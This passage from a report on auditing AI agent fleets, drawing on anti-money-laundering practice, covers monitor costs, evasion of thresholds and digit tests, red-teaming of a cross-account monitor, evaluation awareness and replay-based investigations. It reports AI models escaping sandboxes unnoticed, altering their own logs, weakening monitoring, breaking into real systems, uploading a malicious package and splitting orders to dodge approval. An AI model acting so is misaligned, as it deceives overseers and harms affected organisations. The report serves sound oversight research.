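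The improved version used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false-positive rate, but caught fewer harmful runs. If 2% of runs were harmful, about 20% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 12% of the alerts from auditing every action. But the difference in false alarms comes from only four runs. On a separate validation set, the improved version flagged 24.2% of harmless runs.

Some of the recall was also accidental, because Anthropic's safety filters refused to process certain records, mostly from harmful runs, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Without those refusals, the improved version's recall could be as low as 55.6%. One refusal depended on the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots, and a harmless task could contain the same word.

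Zhang and colleagues then simulated two attacks on groups of agents, one to steal a secret key and one to destroy a data store. Screening cut token use by 82% and 86%, and the auditor still caught all ten attacks in each simulation, without a false alarm in the ten harmless runs. Most of the savings came from the harmless runs, in which the rules triggered one audit in one simulation and none in the other. The harmless runs didn't include legitimate sensitive operations, such as an administrator deleting old data, so screening would probably save less in a real fleet.

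A classifier that reads the model's activations can also serve as a first stage. The one by Alfano and colleagues reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% when it ran on a separate chip with 64 users. If it screened 10 million harmless sessions with a false-positive rate of 0.56%, a language model would need to read only 56,000 of them. The two stages might still make the same mistakes, since both could flag harmless security work.

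### The cost to people wrongly flagged

False alerts can also harm customers, and how much depends on what the company does before anyone reviews the case. If it suspended all 10,079 accounts flagged in the first example, the five reviewers would need about 22 weeks to clear them, and a harmless customer at the end of the queue would lose access for that whole time. If the suspended agents answered the customer's phones or paid its suppliers, much of that customer's business could stop.

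At a false-positive rate of 1.47% per conversation, someone with 200 harmless conversations in a month would have about a 95% chance of at least one wrongful refusal that month, if the errors were independent. In practice, the errors probably fall on the same people repeatedly. The security testers in the earlier example were about 200 times as likely to be flagged as other harmless customers, although the test's overall false-positive rate was 1%. Companies should therefore measure false alarms separately for different groups of customers.

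Bank customers often can't find out why they came under suspicion. In *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026) explain that rules against "tipping off" limit what a bank can tell customers, and that even the bank may not understand how a complex model reached its result. A suspicion based on patterns across many transactions is also harder to contest than one based on a single deposit. Pavlidis and colleagues warn that models can learn biases from past data and flag certain groups or regions too often. Suspicion can also spread to people who did nothing unusual. According to Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, US lawmakers have alleged that federal agencies encouraged banks to search for and report customers who matched broad criteria.

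Companies that monitor AI agents usually have more freedom to explain their alerts, since tipping-off rules concern reports of suspected financial crime. They could tell a customer which activity caused an alert and have a person hear any appeal. While a case awaits review, they could block only the risky action, such as a large data export, and leave the customer's other agents running. They could also delete alerts that a reviewer has dismissed, so that these don't count against the customer later.

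## How those being watched adapt

A test's error rate holds only while people and agents behave as they did when it was measured. Once they know about the test, they can change the amounts, timing or accounts they use, and studies of financial limits show that people do this.

### What people did when limits appeared

In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended that cryptocurrency exchanges check the identity of customers who trade $1,000 or more. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, examined 150 million trades from two months of 2020 on 66 exchanges in 12 countries. Trades just below the limit were unusually common on exchanges that had to check only the larger trades, but not on exchanges that had to check every customer or on those in member countries that hadn't yet adopted the standard.

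Nershi also compared trades on exchanges in the British Virgin Islands before and after a limit took effect there. The share of trades within $50 below the limit rose, and so did the share within $10. Neither share rose on unregulated exchanges over the same period, and trades in the British Virgin Islands didn't bunch below other round numbers. The new limit therefore explains the bunching much better than a general preference for round numbers does.

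The identity check was free, and customers had to pass it only once. Nershi points out that criminals have another reason to avoid it because they want to stay hidden from the police. Some customers may just have disliked handing over their documents, and we can't distinguish them from the criminals by their trades alone.

Insiders respond to limits too. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below certain values. Construction and service contracts then bunched just below those values, as did goods contracts to a lesser degree. An earlier version of the study (Palguta, 2016) found that the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners. The officials who set a contract's value are in much the same position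 as a company that knows the limits and writes its agents' instructions.

People can also switch to a different method. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) describes a rise in structuring in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed many businesses that take cash. It attributes the rise to criminals who had been mixing their money with the takings of such businesses and had to make small deposits once the businesses closed. The study relies on banks' reports of suspicious activity, so a change in what banks noticed or reported could explain part of the rise.

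In this case the switch made criminals easier to catch, but a switch could just as easily make them harder to catch. If a company tightens its limit on agents' payments and the alerts stop, the auditor should check whether expense claims or gift-card purchases have gone up. Saving a few months of data from before a new limit also helps, since the agents may never behave that way again.

### Traders who know Benford's law

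Someone who invents numbers can adapt to digit analysis by choosing first digits in the proportions that Benford's law predicts. Barabesi and colleagues designed their tests to catch this behavior in customs declarations. In their model, a trader builds each false value from two independent numbers:

significand of the false value = first digit of A + fractional part of B's significand

A trader can try to pass a first-digit test by taking the first digit of a false value from a number A, which follows Benford's law, and the remaining digits from a number B, which can come from anywhere. If A is 3.27 and B is 7.81, the false value has the significand 3.81, and the trader might declare €38,100. Barabesi and colleagues give two reasons to expect this method: first-digit tests are the popular ones, and legal and administrative constraints may prevent a trader from fabricating every digit freely.

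The later digits still contain evidence because Benford's law applies to them as well. If u is the fractional part of the significand, its probability density under the law is

f(u) = the sum over d from 1 to 9 of log10(e) / (d + u).

The density falls from about 1.23 at u = 0 to 0.84 at u = 1. As a result, about 12.0% of second digits should be 0 and only 8.5% should be 9, whereas a trader who picks later digits evenly would produce 10% of each. The second digit also depends on the first. It should be 0 about 13.8% of the time after a 1, but only 10.5% after a 9. Even if B also follows Benford's law, joining it to an unrelated first digit removes this dependence, although the effect is small.

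The combined test has two parts. One measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative shares of the fractional parts and those expected under the distribution above.

The other part uses the fact that, under Benford's law, the significands of the numbers starting with each digit add up to about the same total. In 1,000 numbers that follow the law, about 301 start with 1 and have an average significand of 1.44, while about 46 start with 9 and average 9.49. Each group's significands total about 434. A statistic based on all nine totals depends on every digit, so Barabesi and colleagues subtract the ordinary first-digit chi-squared from it, which leaves mostly the contribution of the later digits. For unmanipulated numbers, the difference exceeds 6.6 only about 1% of the time.

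Each part gives a p-value, and the combined test takes the smaller one. It then checks how often simulated honest data would produce a value that small, so running two tests doesn't increase the false-positive rate.

The table shows how often three tests detected fabrication in simulated samples of 500 numbers, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Each row uses a different source for the trader's later digits.

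| Source of later digits | First-digit test | First-two-digits test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 5 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 56.4% |
| Lognormal, narrow spread (shape 0.3) | 1.1% | 45.1% | 99.6% |
| Lognormal, wider spread (shape 0.6) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| Generalized Benford (parameter 3) | 1.2% | 21.7% | 96.9% |

The first-digit test is useless here because it flags fabricated samples no more often than honest ones. The combined test is much better, but the share of fabricated samples it flags ranges from nearly all to 7.9%. It does worst with the wider lognormal numbers because their digits already come close to Benford's law. Barabesi and colleagues include evenly drawn numbers to represent those people make up, since people are often thought to favor simple distributions, but they don't test this assumption on people.

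Every value in these samples was false. An agent that invented only a tenth of its payments would be much harder to catch.

Rounding can cause false alarms. When honest values had three significant digits, the combined test flagged 1.6% of samples instead of 1%, but when they had only two, it flagged every sample. An agent that buys cheap items at whole-dollar prices, such as $48, would fail for this reason alone. Barabesi and colleagues deal with this by rounding the simulated honest data in the same way as the real data, which slightly reduces the test's power.

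They then examined two traders whom customs investigators in an EU country already considered suspicious.

| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 290 | 2,298 |
| First-digit test | p ≈ 0.6 | p = 0.58 |
| Gap in the fractional parts | p < 0.01 | p ≈ 0.002 |
| Difference between the two statistics | p < 0.0001 | p ≈ 0.04 |
| Combined test | p < 0.01 | p = 0.004 |

Both traders easily pass the usual test of first digits but fail the new test of later digits. Benford's law usually fits a trader's declarations if the number of different goods is at least a fifth of the number of transactions. For Trader B it was only about a twentieth, so even an honest trader's digits might not have followed the law. It is therefore surprising that Trader B's first digits match so closely, and the unsurprising mismatch in the later digits is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

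Barabesi and colleagues say they can't identify this kind of manipulation with certainty, because unforeseen but lawful trading conditions might also affect the digits. They recommend further checks and leave it to the authorities to establish whether anyone committed fraud. Because they chose traders already under suspicion, the two cases don't show how many ordinary traders the test would flag.

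Dishonest traders can learn about the new test too, since Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2026) published it in a journal and the code is online. An AI agent could easily write a program that makes all the digits pass the test. It would have more trouble making the same amounts match the supplier's invoices and the bank statement.

### Two months of attacks on one monitor

In a similar contest, six testers spent two months trying to get hacking exercises past successive versions of Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs. They knew how the monitor worked, could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped sessions, and could clear its memory and start again. GPT-5.2 could solve the exercises but the weaker attacking models mostly couldn't, so success depended on getting help from GPT-5.2.

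The testers found that parts of one attack could end up in separate groups, which delayed review. Ambiguous sessions could also stay in the monitor's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to compare each request with several related groups instead of only the nearest, remove duplicate sessions, and show the reviewing model only the most suspicious ones. In the exercise, the monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation.

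Brown and colleagues built the monitor to catch attacks split among accounts, and were surprised that it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Testers reused variations of the same attempt under new user IDs, so the monitor had several versions to compare. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while more activity in the same conversation helped only at first.

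Adapting takes practice, which is encouraging for auditors. A person who needs 50 attempts to get past a monitor leaves 50 records, and opening a new account doesn't erase them. The benefit depends on the attempts resembling each other and on the company keeping the records long enough.

The exercise was harder on the monitor than real use in some ways, since outsiders can't normally see suspicion scores or clear the memory. It was easier in others, since many more than six people might attack a large provider, and they can use agents to generate attempts. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

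### What an auditor can do

The simplest response is to keep the test secret. A company can't hide a limit set by law, but it doesn't have to announce the score at which it reviews an account. Secrecy makes it harder for honest customers to avoid false alarms, though, and it conflicts with telling a flagged customer what caused the alert. Customers can also discover a secret limit by testing it. If a system immediately refuses every payment above a fixed limit, a customer can find any limit under $1,000 to the nearest dollar in ten attempts, by halving the range each time. The company could delay its response so that customers can't tell which action caused it, but any harm would continue in the meantime.

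Nobody can avoid a random audit by changing their behavior, because the selection doesn't depend on it. But when harm is rare, random audits take many hours to find it. If one account in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 accounts has only about a 10% chance of including a harmful one, and reviewing the sample takes about 333 hours at 20 minutes per account. Random audits make more sense for common violations, such as purchasing agents skipping a required approval.

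An auditor can also run several tests that rely on different evidence, so that avoiding one makes it harder to avoid another. For example, payments made smaller to avoid a bunching test may still show up in a test of daily totals, and spreading them over weeks to avoid the second test delays the purchase. Running more tests also produces more false alarms, up to five times as many with five tests that have the same false-positive rate.

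Providers can make new accounts harder to open. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker can create as many accounts as needed, which causes much of the difficulty in their setting. A provider could require a verified identity or a deposit, or start every account with a low limit that rises over several months. All of these measures inconvenience honest customers, and identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents. They also give old accounts resale value, so attackers may buy or steal accounts instead of opening them.

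Nershi's results suggest that another option is to have no threshold, since trades didn't bunch on exchanges that checked every customer. For a fleet, that could mean requiring approval for every purchase, but then people would have to approve thousands of trivial ones.

### When a penalty deters

An auditor doesn't need to catch every violation if getting caught costs enough. Suppose a violation brings a gain G if nobody detects it. If somebody does, the violator loses the gain and pays a penalty L. With detection probability p, the expected result is

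(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is negative, and the violation doesn't pay, when

p > G / (G + L).

If a violation brings a gain G of 1 and a penalty L of 9, the probability p of getting caught must exceed 10% to deter it. An auditor whose test has a recall of 80% must then apply it to more than 12.5% of cases, chosen at random, since 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. If the violator keeps the gain after getting caught, p must exceed G / L, or about 11%.

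False alarms weaken deterrence, because people who might pay the penalty anyway have less reason to be honest. Suppose the company penalizes everyone who is flagged, without a review, and 5% of honest customers are flagged. A violation then stops paying only when

(1 − p) × 1 < (p − 0.05) × 9,

which means that p must exceed 14.5%. Reviewing alerts before imposing penalties brings the figure back toward 10%.

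The calculation also assumes that the violator knows roughly how likely detection is and cares about the penalty. An attacker using throwaway accounts has little reason to care. If the attacker gains $100 from each account and can replace a closed one for $2, the probability of detection, p, must exceed 100/102, or about 98%, to deter the attacker. Testing every account with a recall of 80% would raise p to only 80%.

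Raising the replacement cost to slightly more than $25 per account would deter this attacker if the auditor applied a test with 80% recall to every account. If the auditor tested only one account in eight, the replacement cost would have to exceed $900, and few honest customers would accept a deposit that large.

Linking accounts can achieve the same effect without a large deposit. Suppose the attacker has 40 accounts that cost $25 each to replace. If the company closes only the accounts it catches, it must detect 80% of them to make the scheme unprofitable. But if catching one account leads the company to close all 40 before the attacker gains anything, the attacker risks losing the $4,000 gain plus $1,000 in replacement costs. The company then needs an 80% chance of catching at least one account. If the accounts are equally likely to be caught and the detections are independent, a chance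 of about 4% per account is enough:

1 − 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.80.

This depends on the company having linked the accounts correctly.

It is less clear what a penalty would mean for an agent. An agent has no money of its own to lose, and it may be one of hundreds of copies. The company can shut it down or take away its access to payments, which prevents further harm by that agent. But this deters misconduct only if the model considers such consequences when it decides what to do. A claims agent that settles every claim slightly too low because of an unnoticed error isn't weighing gains against penalties, so the threat of a penalty wouldn't change its behavior.

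Penalties can work on the people responsible for agents. A contract could make the company that deploys an agent pay for damage or lose access to the model, which would give the company a reason to supervise the agent. A developer can also retrain the model, which changes it directly instead of threatening it, but the developer has to be careful how it uses the audit results.

### Models trained to pass the test

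Training can teach a model to avoid alerts even if nobody intends it and the model has no information about the audit. Suppose a company trains purchasing agents by rewarding completed purchases and subtracting points whenever a bunching test raises an alert. The agents can earn a higher reward by no longer splitting purchases, or by splitting them into amounts that the test doesn't cover. Both avoid the penalty, so training may produce either one.

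Keeping a second test out of training lets the auditor find out whether the agents have stopped splitting purchases or only learned to pass the first test. Suppose alerts from the bunching test, which was used in training, fall from 200 a month to 10, while alerts from a test of daily totals, which was not, fall only from 150 to 140. The agents have probably learned to pass the bunching test and still split purchases.

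Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful to monitors. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways in which training may do this. One is pressure from a monitor whose verdict affects the model's reward. Another is a mistake that lets the reasoning influence the grade when the developer meant to grade only the answer.

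Choosing between finished models can have a similar effect. If a company builds 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alerts in a test, it may have picked the most honest version or the one whose misconduct the test is worst at detecting. A separate test, which the company didn't use to choose the version, gives a fairer comparison.

Deliberate evasion and evasion learned in training need different remedies. Secrecy and penalties can discourage a customer who is trying to avoid detection, but they don't help if the test's results are part of the model's reward. Keeping a test out of training protects against learned avoidance but doesn't stop a dishonest customer. It also prevents the company from using that test to improve its agents.

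The two causes can also combine. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about their own situation during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. Although this training was meant only to make the models more capable, a model that has learned to notice signs of a test could later use that ability to behave differently during one.

### Agents that suspect an audit

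*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of models before their release. The institute concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

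Many of the figures come from a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

A model may consider that it could be in a test without concluding that it is, and neither thought proves that it behaved differently as a result. But there is some evidence that suspicion affects results. Bharadwaj's summary on the Alignment Forum of research by the AI company Goodfire and the institute reports that, among models whose weights anyone can download, newer ones more often mentioned that they might be in a test, and that this made them appear safer than they were.

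An announced audit measures how agents behave when they have reason to think someone is watching. If an agent breaks the rules even then, the auditor has found a real problem. A clean result is less informative, because the agent may have been careful only during the audit. Announcing the audit may also leave the auditor with less evidence, if agents write down less of their reasoning.

Ledger audits have an advantage here because they can use records of ordinary work, and agents don't need to know which sessions an auditor will read. The audits also don't depend on written reasoning. But actions alone can be hard to judge. In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what they can do, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded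 without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The institute was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which suggests long schemes remain easier to detect than short ones.

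Agents may also interfere with the records. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own run logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, so a monitor could see what they were trying to do. An auditor with only logs the agents could edit might have missed these attempts.

An auditor can measure how much announcing an audit changes agents' behavior. Suppose a company randomly selects half of 1,000 similar purchases and tells the agents making them that an auditor will review their work. If agents split 1% of the purchases with the notice and 4% of those without it, the difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The true effect of feeling watched could be larger, because agents that received no notice may suspect an audit anyway.

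A model may even help build its own audit. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems used to evaluate them. A model with bad intentions could sabotage such tools. A company that uses agents to write its audit software can reduce this risk by using a different model from the one under audit and having a person check the code.

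## Investigating alerts and measuring what the audit misses

An alert becomes a finding when an investigator can say what happened, which rule it broke and why the innocent explanations fail. Bank investigators examine account records and question customers. An auditor of agents can use records and questions too, but can also rerun the agent to test an explanation.

### One alert, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a property company has 300 agents that arrange repairs, and a manager must approve any order of $2,000 or more. A bunching test flags the agent repair-07 because it placed 38 orders between $1,800 and $1,999 in one week, when it normally places about three.

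The auditor first preserves the records by copying the ledger rows, session logs, instructions, stored notes, tool results and settings, noting the model version, and saving a hash of each file. This can't wait, because the agent is still working and may overwrite its notes.

Next, the auditor lists possible explanations and the traces each would leave in the records. Doing this before searching makes it harder to interpret the evidence to fit a favorite theory.

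| Explanation | What the auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A software update changed how agents write orders | Other agents with the update show the same rise from the same day |
| A batch job, such as yearly inspections | The same work at the same price in many buildings, and a similar peak last year |
| A new customer has costlier repairs | The extra orders are for new buildings, and orders above $2,000 rise too |
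| The agent splits repairs to avoid approval | Several orders for one fault, adding up to $2,000 or more |

The evidence supports two of these. Twenty orders are boiler inspections at $1,850 each, in 20 buildings, and the agent placed 19 such orders in the same week last year. Another 16 orders cover only eight repairs, each split into two orders and totaling between $3,650 and $3,950. The last two orders are ordinary. None of the orders is for a new building, and the 99 other agents with the latest update split no repairs.

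Tenants and contractors confirm that the eight repairs took place at normal prices, so there is no sign of theft. But the agent bypassed approval eight times, and its stored notes suggest why. After a tenant had waited three days for heating, the agent wrote, "Orders under $2,000 go through the same day."

The auditor could ask the agent whether this note was the reason, as a fraud investigator would interview an employee, but the answer would be weak evidence. Anthropic ran into this problem after Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation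 and said it shouldn't have relied only on what the models said they believed.

Anthropic also paused the record of the most serious incident at many points and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged this possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note.

### Running the agent again with one thing changed

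An auditor can rerun an agent from an earlier point with different instructions to estimate what it would have done, which an accountant can't do with a clerk. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about why an agent failed need this kind of experiment, because someone who only reads the transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it.

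In the invented case, the auditor restores repair-07 to the moment before it placed the first order for one of the eight repairs. The auditor replaces the real tools with simulated ones so no contractor receives a second order, then runs three versions 20 times each.

| Stored notes | Runs in which the agent split the repair |
|---|---|
| Original | 17 of 20 |
| Sentence about the $2,000 limit removed | 2 of 20 |
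| Sentence replaced by an unrelated one of the same length | 3 of 20 |

The sentence clearly makes splitting more common. The third version is there to check that the effect comes from removing that sentence and not just from shortening the notes. Since the agent sometimes splits repairs even without the sentence, deleting it may not solve the whole problem.

Anthropic used replays to test whether a model's stated belief explained its actions. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. If that belief explained the upload, evidence that the internet was real should have prevented it. Anthropic added such evidence just before the model committed to the plan. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside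 the test stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

In contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it recognized as real, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The two models therefore seem to need different fixes, although both broke into real systems.

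Replay can also help locate the decision that led to the harm. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that an agent usually decides on an improper refund at an earlier step than the one that issues it. Shah's method has the agent redo each step many times and continue from there. The decisive step is the last one that, when redone, still significantly changes the outcome. Shah has tested this only on artificial examples with known answers.

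Language models can suggest which action caused an agent to fail. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gave 13 models the records of 62 failed office tasks and asked them to replace one action in each. The original agent then continued from that point. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with repeating the original action, but for five of the failures, no model's replacement worked. A suggested cause is therefore worth testing before acting on it.

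### When a replay misleads

A model's output can vary between identical runs. According to Shah, this happens with hosted models even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove most randomness. A single replay is therefore weak evidence, and the original run may have been atypical. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model usually kept attacking.

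The auditor also needs to rerun the original version unchanged. Otherwise a company might credit a corrected instruction for a success the agent would have had on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis subtract the chance of success on an unchanged rerun from every score.

Changes in the environment are harder to rule out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. An auditor should compare an unedited replay with the original run, because replays that match one another can all be wrong. The experiment used a fixed program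 instead of a model, and the final result of the task never changed, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real agent.

Predictions from replays of real conversations can be far off. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the live system. Better simulation reduces these differences. When they asked a model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated coding work, itchose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator got access to the original run, the matching code, past tool results and read-only network services.

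An edit can also create a situation that never existed. If the auditor removed the sentence from repair-07's notes after the agent had placed the first of two orders, the agent would find half a repair already ordered and no reason for it.

Finally, the agent may notice that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge which of its own runs came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of runs from standard tests but also labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It labeled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones, so an agent is less likely to notice a test that replays real work than one that uses an invented scenario.

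What made the agent suspect a test also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. A strange request would probably make the agent suspicious in live work as well, so the replay may still be representative. An unconvincing simulated tool causes suspicion that wouldn't arise in live work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so an agent's silence doesn't show that it missed the test.

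Anthropic faced this uncertainty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result means for real systems.

### Suspensions, withdrawals and appeals

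Before suspending an account, a company should have:

- specific actions that broke a stated rule or caused identifiable harm
- evidence that the account's owner was responsible, and not a thief with a stolen password
- a record of the innocent explanations it checked and why they failed
- agreement from a second reviewer, who judged the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion

Before withdrawing an agent, the company should show that the problem lies in the agent and is likely to continue, but it doesn't have to show intent or identify a guilty person. Withdrawing one copy achieves little if every copy has the same fault. For repair-07, it makes more sense to delete the sentence, search the other agents' notes for similar ones, tell the manager about the eight repairs, and require approval for all the agent's orders for a month.

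Weaker evidence can justify a temporary stop if waiting is dangerous and stopping causes little disruption. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access, before it had confirmed any break-in. Stopping a customer's agents causes more disruption, so that stop should end on a fixed date unless a reviewer renews it.

Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should hear any appeal. The customer needs to know which actions and which rule are at issue, and should be able to submit records the company lacks, such as a contract that explains the payments. The company may have to withhold its evidence linking the accounts from the customer, but the person hearing the appeal should see it. If the appeal succeeds, the company should restore the account and reconsider every account it suspended for being linked to it. The company should also keep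 the preserved records until the time for appeals has passed.

In serious cases, an outside investigator can check the company's account of what happened. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, access to records from before and after the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

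### Estimating how much the audit missed

Reviewing alerts shows how many are correct, but not how many harmful cases raised no alert. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The company later discovered a fourth in a set of runs the search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

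The first search went wrong because it left out some sessions, so the auditor should check which sessions a search covers before checking its accuracy. The second search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but with so few incidents, a search that catches only half of them on average would still find all four about 6% of the time.

**Seeded cases** provide a larger test. Suppose an auditor has test agents split 50 purchases, using accounts the auditor controls, and doesn't tell the reviewers. If the audit finds 40, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67 to 89%. If seven of the ten missed cases raised no alert and reviewers dismissed the other three, the company needs to improve both the test that raises alerts and the reviews.

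Seeded cases overstate recall if they are easier to find than real ones, and they test only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. Copying real past cases helps, as does having someone unfamiliar with the tests design the rest. UK AISI used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to check a monitor that looks for it. The monitor may still miss some cheating, so the institute treats the monitor's counts as minimums.

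**A random sample below the alert threshold** can reveal harm that nobody planned for. Suppose tests flag 2,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm that 300 are harmful. The auditor also reads 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and finds two harmful ones. This suggests that the tests missed about 400 harmful sessions, for a recall of 43%. But with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 1,440 missed sessions, so recall could be between 17% and 86%.

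Banks often look just below the threshold instead. In below-the-line testing, as the Wolfsberg Group describes it, a bank lowers the threshold to see where it starts to miss suspicious activity. This takes less reading if most missed cases have fairly high scores, but it can't find a scheme whose score is completely ordinary. An auditor can sample heavily near the threshold and lightly elsewhere, then weight the results by the size of each group.

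**A clean sample** has limits too. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 random sessions and finds nothing harmful. If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

In a fleet with 10 million sessions, a limit of 0.1% would still allow 10,000 harmful ones. Lowering that to 100 would take a sample of about 300,000 sessions in which reviewers found no harmful ones. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful session they read. If they recognize only half, the 0.1% limit doubles to 0.2%. For harm spread over many sessions, the auditor should sample whole accounts or groups of linked accounts instead.

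**Overlap between two methods** provides another estimate. Suppose a totals test finds 40 harmful accounts, link analysis finds 30, and 12 accounts are on both lists. Link analysis found 12 of the 40 accounts on the first list, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all harmful accounts, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two methods together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 accounts, so they missed about 42. Allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the estimated total of 100 accounts is about 65 to 130.

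The method assumes that a case found by one test is as likely as any other to be found by the second. In practice, some cases are easy for both tests to find. Suppose there are 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. The totals test finds 30 easy and 10 hard cases, and link analysis finds 25 easy and 5 hard. Even if the tests are independent within each group, both should find about 15 of the same easy cases and one of the same hard cases. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 16 = 75, so the auditor would estimate that the tests missed 21 cases when they actually missed 46.

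Methods that specialize in different cases instead make the estimate too high, because their findings overlap less. False alarms that reviewers mistake for harm also raise the estimate, since two methods rarely make the same random mistake. Both the formula and a comparison of lists fail to account for cases that neither method can find.

### What one company cannot see

All these estimates cover only the records the auditor can see. In the laundering example from the first section, the thief's bank sees only a company paying a consultant, while another bank has the record of the stolen money.

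Besides filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, US banks can share information with each other under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act. Sharing is voluntary, and the section protects participating banks from liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. In the laundering example, the thief's bank could ask the company's bank where the money came from.

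FinCEN clarified in June 2026 that banks may use the program for suspected fraud as well as money laundering and terrorist financing. The U.S. Treasury's examples of what they can share include network addresses, security video and groups of accounts with similar identifying details, which are also useful in link analysis. According to Willkie (2026), a bank doesn't have to identify the proceeds of a particular fraud before sharing information, but it can't share a suspicious activity report or reveal that one exists.

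McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* adds that a bank may send information about someone who isn't known to be the other bank's customer. The recipient can use it to decide whether to open or keep an account. This can stop a criminal from moving to another bank, but it could also spread a mistaken suspicion about an innocent customer.

The closest counterpart among AI companies is a March 2025 agreement between Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. The table compares the two arrangements, and its details of the agreement come from the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

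| | Section 314(b) | Frontier Model Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|
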